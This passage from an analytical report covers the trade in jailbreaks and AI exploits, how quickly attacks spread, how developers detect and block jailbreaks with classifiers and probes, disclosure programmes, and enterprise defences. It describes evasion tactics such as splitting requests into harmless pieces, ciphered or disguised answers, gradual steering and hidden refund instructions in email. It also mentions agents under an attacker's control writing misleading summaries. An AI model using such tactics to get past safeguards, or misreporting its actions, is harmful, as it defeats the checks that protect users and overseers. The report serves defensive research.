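| Trim's jailbreak advice | Not known | A free forum tutorial | 82 or 100 days to a product | Not known | Partly, since he also suggested other models |
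| WormGPT and its imitators | Sellers who used existing models | Adverts, often under the same name | 42 days from launch to a rival product | No planned fix, though a routine shutdown ended three services | Yes for closed models, no for open-weight ones |
| Storm-2139's stolen keys | Members of the group | A program for customers | Not known | At least 53 days | Yes, by cancelling every stolen key |
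| The Fable 5 jailbreak | Amazon researchers | A report that reached the government | No known attack | Suspension within 3 days of release, return with a new classifier 19 days later | Largely, according to Anthropic |
| Flaws in AI software | Varied | Public advisories | About 20 hours for Langflow | Different for every server | Yes, if each operator installs it |

In most of these cases, many of the people who used a method had not discovered it. Storm-2139's customers never had to look for a key, and the Langflow attackers started from a description written to help defenders. Amazon's jailbreak is the only method in the table with no known criminal use.

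The cases differ most in who has to act, which may be one developer or thousands of separate operators.

The times are hard to compare because Trim spent months building a product, while an attacker who wanted to break into a Langflow server needed only a script.

### A model of exposure

A simple model shows why a few days can matter so much. Suppose that ten people have a working jailbreak and that this number doubles every day. After *t* days, 10 × 2^*t* people have it. Exposure can then be counted in user-days, where one user-day means that one person has a working method for one day. If a fix arrives on day *T* and works for everyone at once, the total is

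$$\int_0^T 10 \cdot 2^t \, dt = \frac{10\,(2^T - 1)}{\ln 2}.$$

A fix on day 7 allows about 1,830 user-days of exposure, while a fix on day 3 allows about 101, nearly 95% less. If the number of holders doubles every 12 hours instead, the developer has to finish the fix in just under two days to keep exposure at 101 user-days.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how the method spreads. If ten new people got the jailbreak each day, with no doubling, exposure would total 315 user-days with a fix on day 7 and 75 with a fix on day 3. The delay would multiply exposure by about 4 instead of 18. Growth also has to stop eventually. If only 200 people ever wanted the jailbreak, daily doubling would end during the fifth day, and exposure by day 7 would be about 810 user-days.

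The starting number matters less, since starting with twenty holders instead of ten would double the exposure, about as much as one day's delay. The model also treats all users alike, although one criminal with an automated scanner may do more harm in a day than a hundred people who make a chatbot swear.

Real counts of how an attack spreads are rare. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports one from Google's threat intelligence group, for a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven. Going from one group to six in three days would mean doubling about every 28 hours. However, each group may have built its own exploit from the announcement rather than getting it from another group.

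### Spread also warns the defender

A method that many people use is easier for developers to notice, because it leaves traces in their logs and their staff can read public posts about it. Some jailbreakers have therefore tried to keep their prompts off public platforms. Recent forum complaints about jailbreaks that fail within days suggest that developers soon block widely shared methods, although a routine model update can also break a prompt.

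The model can include this. Suppose the developer notices a jailbreak after about 100 user-days and then needs two days to deploy a fix. Suppose also that wide use begins when 320 people have the jailbreak.

| Time for the number of holders to double | Developer notices | Defender's window | Fix in place | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | Day 5.8 | 14.2 days | Day 7.8 | 170 user-days |
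| 1 day | Day 3.0 | 2.0 days | Day 5.0 | 450 user-days |
| 12 hours | Day 2.0 | 13 hours | Day 4.0 | 1,720 user-days |

When a method spreads faster, the developer notices it sooner and finishes the fix earlier. But total exposure is ten times as high in the fastest case as in the slowest, because the number of people who have the method keeps growing during the two days of repair. Fast spread is therefore most harmful when repairs are slow, because if the developer could fix the problem instantly, exposure would be about 100 user-days in all three cases.

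A secret method can also do more harm than a public one. If the original ten people tell nobody and use the jailbreak for 100 days, exposure reaches 1,000 user-days. That is more than twice the total for a jailbreak whose number of users doubles daily until a fix arrives on day 5.

Defenders do best when they learn of a method before it spreads. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that Google discovered a criminal group's exploit before the group could carry out a planned mass attack, and told the software's maker about the flaw.

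### Attacks before and after disclosure

Researchers have much better data on the spread of ordinary software exploits than on jailbreaks. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company, and had records of programs downloaded on 11 million computers. They listed malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws, then checked when each file first appeared. If a file was older than the disclosure, attackers had known about the flaw before the public did.

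"Before We Knew It" reports 18 software flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers used before the flaws were publicly disclosed. On average, attackers had used them for 312 days before disclosure. Fifteen of the flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied in that period. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

One would expect this pattern if a few people use a method quietly and many others adopt it once it becomes public. The size of the increase is uncertain. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards, so some of the increase may come from the change in measurement. Their data came only from Symantec customers who had agreed to share it. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years, partly because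 some attackers kept changing their files.

These figures are now dated. In 2012 the main question was how long attackers could use a flaw in secret, while more recent studies mostly measure how soon attackers start using a flaw once it or its fix is public.

### How quickly attackers use software flaws now

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, calculates the average time from the release of a fix to the first known exploitation of the flaw. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives averages of 63 days for 2018 to 2019, 44 days for 2020 to early 2021 and 32 days for 2021 to 2022. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* gives five days for 2023. The latest estimate in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) is minus seven days, which means that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the fix.

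An average like this can mislead because a few long secret campaigns pull it down. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix, and a tenth 160 days before it. The average is minus seven days, although defenders had ten days to install the fix in nine of the ten cases. A growing share of zero-days can also lower the average, even if nobody exploits published flaws any faster. That share rose from about 61% to 70% in 2023.

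Mandiant's annual report covers only some attacks because it draws on the company's own investigations of break-ins. CPO Magazine reports that the date of first exploitation is often unpublished or given only as a month or quarter, so some of Mandiant's dates are estimates.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, starts the clock when a flaw's CVE entry appears. It uses that date as a stand-in for when defenders learn of the flaw, as Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, explains. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The counts behind those medians give a less dramatic picture:

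| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | January to June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year later | 36.2% | 29.9% |

Of the flaws newly exploited in 2025, attackers had exploited 38.0% by the end of the first month after publication, compared with 38.6% in 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than a year old. Among the early attacks, though, fewer came before publication and more came in the weeks after it, when attackers can learn from the published details. VulnCheck describes early exploitation as steady.

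The CVE date is an imperfect starting point. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity says the reality is more complex, and the LMDeploy case shows how much the choice of date can matter. The end point can also be wrong. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, warns that the date a catalogue lists a flaw is not the date attacks began.

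Other estimates of the time from disclosure to exploitation are much shorter. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports on Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026. Rapid7 may be counting a different group of flaws, since its annual report concentrates on severe, newly disclosed ones, while VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers first used years after disclosure.

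The delay may also have shrunk since June. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), VulnCheck has measured shorter times since the summer. Its decoys once recorded an attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller appeared in the US government's database. But Google observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, Help Net Security reports.

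Trade between criminals can also shorten the later stages of an attack. Kutscher reports that in 2022 intruders took a median of more than eight hours after a break-in to hand access to a second group. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group often installed the second group's malware during the break-in.

Attackers also seem to be looking for AI keys sooner after they start exploiting a flaw. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that attackers exploited older Langflow flaws for months before using them to look for such keys, but began looking within a week with newer ones. However, VulnCheck, which supplied the data, first saw anyone look for AI keys in May 2026. Flaws that attackers had begun exploiting long before then could only show a long delay, so the comparison exaggerates how much faster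 attackers have become.

### Does AI speed up the writing of exploits?

If AI can turn an advisory into an exploit, attackers no longer have to wait for a skilled programmer to write one. Google expects AI to let attackers at all skill levels do this work, and reports that sellers on underground forums already advertise AI tools for it. Neither the forecast nor the adverts measure how much time attackers save.

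Google's counts of exploited flaws provide indirect evidence. Its threat intelligence group recorded 141 from January to August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with about 11 a month in 2025. According to Help Net Security, Google attributes most of the growth to flaws that were already public, and says it is "possible" that AI makes them easier for attackers to exploit. However, the number of new flaws disclosed each month more than doubled between January and August, which also gave attackers more to choose from.

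The amount of public exploit code is growing too. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and the number of flaws with exploits within the same year rose by 16.5%. It links much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which does not work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's researchers check exploit code before adding it to their database. Fake exploits written by AI are now common for well-known flaws, but the researchers most often reject a GitHub project because it contains no exploit code.

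Some of the clearest evidence is about whether models can write working exploits. The criminal chatbots of 2023 wrote none for VICIdial in the *Malla* tests, whereas all eight models in Anthropic's 2026 test could write the exploit from Amazon's report. The two tests used different flaws, so comparing them does not fairly measure progress, and neither shows how many hours an attacker saves. To measure that, researchers would have to give similar people the same flaws, let only some of them use AI, and time how long each takes to write a working exploit.

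### When publication helps defenders

Someone who finds an attack method has to decide whom to tell. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to think about this decision. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, and critics argued that openness would improve security, as it often does for software.

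Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. This group is large for jailbreaks, because a finished prompt takes very little skill to use. On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

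They argue that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a fix, because fixes are quick to write and easy to distribute. AI misuse is often harder to defend against because it exploits ordinary habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases.

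Their questions lead to a different answer for each kind of system.

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can fix a weakness for every user without releasing a patch for attackers to study. Only the developer needs the details to make that fix, so a private report gives defenders most of the benefit of publication without helping attackers. Publication may still help other developers, since strong jailbreaks sometimes work on several models. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a weakness can be removed with a superficial change or is built into the system. The success of reworded prompts in 2023 suggests that the weakness behind many jailbreaks is built in.

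Publication is hard to avoid for deployed software, because operators need to know about a fix to install it, and the fix itself can reveal the flaw. How quickly systems are protected then depends largely on who installs the fix, as IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) shows. IPinfo, which sells data about internet addresses, followed 87,865 websites after the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed a serious flaw on 21 October.

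| Who installs updates | Sites with the fix after 2 days | After 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of each cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

If the numbers changed steadily between those two dates, 1,000 sites in the first group would have been open to attack for a total of about 480 site-days, compared with about 9,900 for 1,000 sites in the second group. Five days after the fix, when most of the cloud sites were still vulnerable, the US cybersecurity agency listed the flaw as used in attacks.

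IPinfo chose hosting companies that it knew to update PHP for their customers, so other hosts may do worse. It also could not detect some fixes that leave the version number unchanged. Even so, the gap is large enough to support Shevlane and Dafoe's point that central control makes a fix easier to spread, and it suggests that they were too optimistic about fixes for software that people maintain themselves. In *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, Poireault (2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers already exploit.

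Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model changes little, because attackers can remove the model's refusals themselves. Publishing an easier way to remove refusals could do more harm. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar case from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Building owners had a reason to do that, but people who want an uncensored model have no reason to replace the one they have. Developers can still learn from a published method when they train their next model.

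Supporters of full disclosure, or publishing a flaw even before a fix exists, argue that public pressure makes companies act faster. Bilge and Dumitras cite two theoretical studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether fixes quickly follow disclosure. The argument is somewhat persuasive for jailbreaks, because many outsiders have no way to report one privately, and a public post may be the only way to get a developer's attention.

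Shevlane and Dafoe reject another common defence of publication, that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, because everyone in a field could use it to excuse the same decision. They suggest that researchers instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. A researcher can also choose how much to reveal, for example by describing a weakness but giving the working prompt only to developers. Skilled attackers might still reconstruct the prompt, but people who can only copy and paste would have to wait for someone to share it.

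## How model developers find and close jailbreaks

To block a jailbreak, a developer has to learn about the method and build a defence that doesn't block too many harmless requests. Until that defence is in place, a seller can keep making money from the method.

### From a report to a repair

Developers learn about jailbreaks from outside reports, public posts, their own logs and red teams, people who attack a system to test it. Software now does much of the searching. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and planned to continue the search after release. That is about as much computing as 80 Nvidia A100 chips would do in a year.

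Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak. For this they need the whole conversation, the exact model version and any system prompt. A screenshot of a harmful answer isn't enough, because the same prompt may fail the next time. They also try the method on other harmful requests to see how much it unblocks, so they can rate its severity.

If the method is dangerous, the developer may want a temporary measure, such as closing the accounts that use the jailbreak, blocking distinctive wording or making an existing classifier stricter. Attackers can get round a wording filter by rewording the prompt, and a stricter classifier blocks harmless requests more often. A more lasting repair is to train a classifier on examples of the attack. The developer can also retrain the model to refuse, but must then check that the model hasn't become worse at ordinary tasks.

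A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of which use a jailbreak, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. Even if the classifier caught all 100 jailbreaks, it would also block about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 98% of the requests it blocked would be harmless. A developer can measure the false positive rate before release with a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores real requests without blocking any.

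After release, staff retry the jailbreak on the live service, which can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. When the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. But according to The Decoder, a technology news site, a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the Institute from checking how well the final safeguards worked. Old jailbreaks may also work again on a new model, so OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against those it had found in earlier rounds.

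The developer can also search its logs for people who used the method before the repair, but only as far back as the logs go. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so if someone began using a jailbreak 40 days before its discovery, Anthropic may no longer be able to see the first ten days of use.

Developers rarely publish how long each step takes. These are rough estimates based on the work involved:

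| Step | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the jailbreak and rate its severity | Hours, or days if it involves long agent tasks |
| Close accounts or block known wording | Hours |
| Generate examples and train a small classifier | Hours to days |
| Test for false positives | Days to weeks |
| Retrain the main model | Weeks or more |
| Search the logs for earlier misuse | Hours for known wording, longer for variations |

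Two cases suggest that testing and agreement can take longer than training a classifier. Anthropic ran one shadow deployment for a month, though it was testing a whole new system and faced no emergency. Fable 5 returned with its new classifier 19 days after its suspension, but that period included talks with the government.

### Rapid Response: learning from one example

In 2024, defences against jailbreaks often failed within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers accept that some attacks will succeed and focus on blocking each new kind quickly.

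They tested this with six attack strategies, such as steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject or writing the request in a cipher. For each strategy, they made three sets of attacks. The defence could learn from a few successful attacks in the first set. The second set used the same strategy on different harmful requests, and the third used a new variant of the strategy, such as a different cipher.

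The most important step was jailbreak proliferation, Peng and colleagues' term for using a language model to generate imitations of a successful jailbreak with other harmful requests. The model made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The researchers then used these imitations, along with harmless prompts, to build five kinds of defence for GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

The best defence was a classifier, fine-tuned on the imitations, that checked each prompt before it reached the model. With just one real example of each strategy, it cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on those strategies and by 93.6% on variants. A filter that looked for patterns in the text also did well on familiar strategies, but much worse on variants.

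The fine-tuned classifier let through 12% of the attacks in the two test sets combined when it trained without the imitations, and about 1.3% when it trained on the full number of them. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, but less consistently.

Peng and colleagues found that all five defences blocked more harmless prompts than before on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, although the increase was very small for the fine-tuned classifier. They note that training on WildChat may have made the classifier better suited to those conversations, so its result may be too favourable.

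"Rapid" here refers to how few examples the defence needs, since the study didn't measure how long a developer would take to notice an attack and respond. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. That would be too late if a single answer could cause serious harm, so they think the approach suits misuse that requires many exchanges. They also chose the variants in advance, whereas real attackers can keep changing a prompt until it gets past the new defence.

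*Rapid Poison* reports that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in production and that attackers can corrupt the examples such a system learns from.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic's earlier safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around these classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or by getting the model to answer in disguised language.

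Such tricks can make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right without them, compared with 32.3% and 49% under two different attacks of this type. A criminal who gets past the classifiers might therefore receive bad advice, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could develop a method that harms the answers less.

The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. It was harder to fool than the old system but needed 50% more computation. They then reduced the computation by splitting the work into two stages.

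The first stage is a linear probe. A language model computes many intermediate values as it writes, and the probe multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced these values. The system averages the score over several pieces of text so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.

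The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the two scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-team tests, the best probe by itself missed about 1.4% of attacks, but the attackers had no chance to adapt those attacks to the probe.

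Red teams also attacked each complete system, trying to find a single method that would get answers to eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues called a method high-risk if more than five of the answers it got had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost compared with the old system | Real requests refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk methods found |
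|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Anthropic's first published version added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the old system in the table added about the same, the final one would add less than 1%.

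It is less certain that the final system is harder to break, because the testers found so few methods. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, and the final system were no better than the two-stage system without a probe, testers would still have about a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk method in 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the old system, the chance would be about 12%. The comparison is also less certain because the researchers protected different models in different tests and changed the questions and rewards along the way.

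Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the first published version to 0.05%. Most of that reduction was already present in the old system in the table, and the final system refuses slightly more requests than the two systems before it. Its false-positive rate is at most 0.05%, since some of the refused requests may have been harmful.

In about 1,736 hours of testing, no one found a method that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's. But experts outside the bounty programme broke the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

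OpenAI has taken a similar approach. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 has classifiers that monitor the model's internal values and can pause an answer while another check decides whether to block it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also did more to train the model itself to refuse. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra's own refusals stopped 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

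### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies reported comes from comparing two leading models in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert could use a publicly known method on the first model but had to develop a new one for the second.

| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time |
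|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading model | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Leading model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cyberattacks | Hours for some jailbreaks |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. These worked on long agent tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact, unlike the attacks that made Claude Opus 4 worse at science. OpenAI blocked these specific methods, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

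These times don't show whether safeguards improved between 2025 and 2026, because the later tests covered a different type of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute says misuse is easier to block when few people have a legitimate reason to ask about the subject, but many people have legitimate reasons to ask about software flaws.

More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. In data from the Gray Swan contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Davies attributes improvements in safeguards to the work developers put into them.

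Expert hours are also becoming a less complete measure. The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026 works even on the best-defended systems. If software does more of the work, an expert may try far more prompts in the same six hours.

Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe people can reuse. If one expert spends seven hours finding a method and 500 people use it, the work averages about 50 seconds per user, so making a jailbreak take longer to find does little to hold back people who copy it.

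The faster a developer blocks a jailbreak, the more time a seller has to spend finding new ones. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and works for 30 days, the seller spends about 14 minutes on research for each day of sales. If it works for a week, that rises to an hour, and if it works for only a day, to seven hours. The seller gains most when a method is hard for others to find and the developer is slow to block it.

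### Who accepts a report, and on what terms

The complaint that outsiders often can't report a jailbreak comes from an AI Frontiers article of August 2026 by Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found jailbreaks in several models, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI. They describe these options:

| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks | A public programme for Fable 5 | No payment or secrecy agreement; researchers can tell other affected developers and publish at an agreed time |
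| Anthropic, for CBRN weapons | A bounty programme that must accept the researcher first | A secrecy agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed |
| OpenAI, for CBRN weapons | A bounty programme that must accept the researcher first | A secrecy agreement that covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| Google | Feedback forms inside the product | No promise of a reply or any action |
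| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Outside the company's bounty programme |
| Meta | No specific route listed | Outside any programme for reporting security flaws |

A bounty programme pays people for the flaws they report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise some of these programmes for lasting only a month or two and covering a narrow range of attacks. A researcher who finds a flaw outside a bounty programme may not know whom to contact. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of answers that included instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

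Researchers may also face legal trouble, because testing a model with harmful requests breaks its usage policy. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules of their security programme. But if the programme excludes jailbreaks, the promise may not cover people who test for them.

Even well-connected testers have limited influence. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on a report. AI Frontiers also objects that developers rate severity using criteria outsiders can't see, and have an incentive to give low ratings because a serious jailbreak makes them look bad.

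This account gives mostly the testers' side. FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, so it could benefit from a system that gave outside testers a larger role. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote some of the secrecy terms directly and praise Anthropic's newer programme, which makes their criticism more credible.

### Why developers want secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a working jailbreak should stay secret until the developer can block it. They object to keeping it secret indefinitely after it is fixed, because outsiders then can't judge how common serious jailbreaks are or how quickly developers respond.

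One argument for keeping some details secret for longer is that an old prompt can still help an attacker write a new one, since a reworded jailbreak may get past a new classifier. This is a better reason to withhold the prompt and the harmful answers than to hide that the jailbreak existed. AI Frontiers proposes roughly this compromise, in which researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay.

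Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme: fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as in Rapid Response. Both statements can be true, because a classifier can block a method quickly while the weakness in the model remains. Google would still have a reason to accept reports, since it could use them to train its classifiers.

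Developers may also worry about being sued. If a company records that it knew about a dangerous jailbreak, a victim's lawyers could use that record as evidence of negligence. AI Frontiers suggests that this gives companies a reason to ignore reports, but it has no direct evidence that any company has done so.

Secrecy agreements can discourage researchers from reporting jailbreaks. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the discussion site Hacker News complained about the secrecy agreement. Low pay may also discourage researchers, because finding a universal jailbreak can take days. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid ways to report, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic's own cyber programme pays nothing, so it depends on people who want the credit or want the flaw fixed.

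### Sharing between companies

A researcher who has signed a secrecy agreement may not be free to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. But members of the Frontier Model Forum can share information about jailbreaks with each other under an agreement the Forum arranged. AI Frontiers recommends that the Forum publish how much its members use this agreement.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearing house to receive reports, rate them, warn every affected developer at the same time and set a deadline for publication. Participating developers would pay for the bounties. The clearing house would be based on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. *From bugs to bypasses*, by the UK AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, also explores how far such methods of handling software flaws can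 work for AI safeguards.

In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. It is at an early stage, and developers don't have to respond to the reports. A full clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models in one place, so anyone who broke into it could get methods that had taken experts hundreds of hours to find, before all the developers had blocked them.

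## What a security programme should change

A company that builds on someone else's model controls its own keys, what its agents can reach and how quickly it can shut those agents down, but it can't retrain the model or read the developer's logs. Much of the work is ordinary security, applied to software that staff may have installed without telling anyone.

### Measures for each kind of good

| What criminals trade | What a company can do | What may still get through |
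|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak methods | Limit what the model's output can trigger, and retest after every model change | New or reworded methods |
| Uncensored models and wrappers | Keep up defences against phishing and malware, and stop staff from using unknown AI services | Attacks written with models that nobody monitors |
| Stolen access | Use short-lived keys, spending limits and alerts | A thief who acts before the key expires |
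| Exploits for AI software | Keep an inventory, update quickly and have an off switch | Attacks that begin before anyone publishes the flaw |
| Malicious plug-ins | Approve plug-ins and versions, and limit their permissions | A trusted plug-in whose maker's account an attacker takes over |

The inventory comes first because the other measures depend on it. Check Point Research found that organisations used ten generative AI tools on average in early 2026. An inventory should list each model and its version, each key and the program that uses it, each plug-in, what each agent can reach, and a contact for each item. Lists kept by hand go out of date, so someone should compare them with bills and network traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, recommends denying access to any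 agent or key that isn't on the list, which also gives staff a good reason to register theirs.

The agencies also advise replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when a job ends. A key that expires after an hour is useless to a reseller who gets a copy the next day. Some API keys stay valid until somebody cancels them, so a company may have to keep the permanent key in one protected place and give its programs temporary ones. That place then becomes an attractive target, as LiteLLM's gateway did.

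With a spending limit of $50 a day, a thief who goes unnoticed for ten days can run up a bill of at most $500, far below the software architect's $25,000. But a thief who uses up the limit also cuts off the company's own service, so each program needs its own key and an alert set well below the limit. Some services only send a warning when the limit is reached and let the spending continue.

Stolen logins need a different check. Help Net Security advises companies to measure how often people normally log in to services such as Slack and GitHub, because agents that control a browser work at a different pace. One forum post described someone using such an agent to break into a company's Notion account.

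Before approving a plug-in, staff should check the publisher's exact name and the files themselves, since FakeGit's operators copied the names and descriptions of real projects. The agencies recommend approving specific versions as well as tools. This stops an automatic update from bringing in hostile code, but it can also delay a security fix, so staff must review new versions quickly. The agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a company shouldn't let an agent choose its own tools.

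Limited permissions reduce the damage when one of these checks fails. In an example from the agencies, a company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent and gives it broad access. The agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who takes over the component can use account functions that should require a new check each time, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every request would block the misuse of account functions, and separating the agents would make it much harder to reach billing and refunds.

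Human approval works only if people have time to think. If an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, reviewers need almost 17 hours. If only the riskiest 40 need approval, they need 20 minutes. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* calls human review a "dangerous fallacy" for very fast agents. This is a strong objection to reviewing everything, but a weaker one to reviewing a few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records. The agencies say that people, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Reviewers also need to see the action itself, because an agent under an attacker's control can write a harmless-sounding summary.

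Finally, a company needs to be able to turn off a plug-in, a single function or the whole agent before a fix exists. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. Staff should practise using them and know who will do the agent's work while it is off. This preparation also helps if a model suddenly becomes unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did.

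### Tests that follow the model and the methods

The results of a yearly test can go out of date within weeks. Jailbreaks that had worked on GPT-3.5 mostly failed after its November 2023 update, so a company that had tested the older version would have overestimated the danger. An update that made the model easier to attack would have left the company with false confidence. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, a yearly test finds it after six months on average, while a weekly test finds it after three and a half days.

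Different events call for different tests:

- After a change to the model, system prompt, plug-ins or permissions, run a set of known attacks automatically.
- When a relevant new method starts to circulate, try it and several variations within a day or two.
- Once or twice a year, and before giving an agent much more power, have skilled people attack the whole system.

The first of these is a regression test, which programmers use to check that a change hasn't brought back an old problem. Each entry in the test set contains an attack, how it enters the system and the action the agent must not take. For a shop's agent, one entry might be an email with hidden instructions to refund someone else's order. The test should check whether the agent called the refund tool, since an agent can refuse in words and still make the payment. The set also needs ordinary requests, to show whether a new safeguard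 has started blocking customers.

One try per attack is too few, because models don't always give the same answer. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 90% chance of failing in a single try. With 20 independent tries, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

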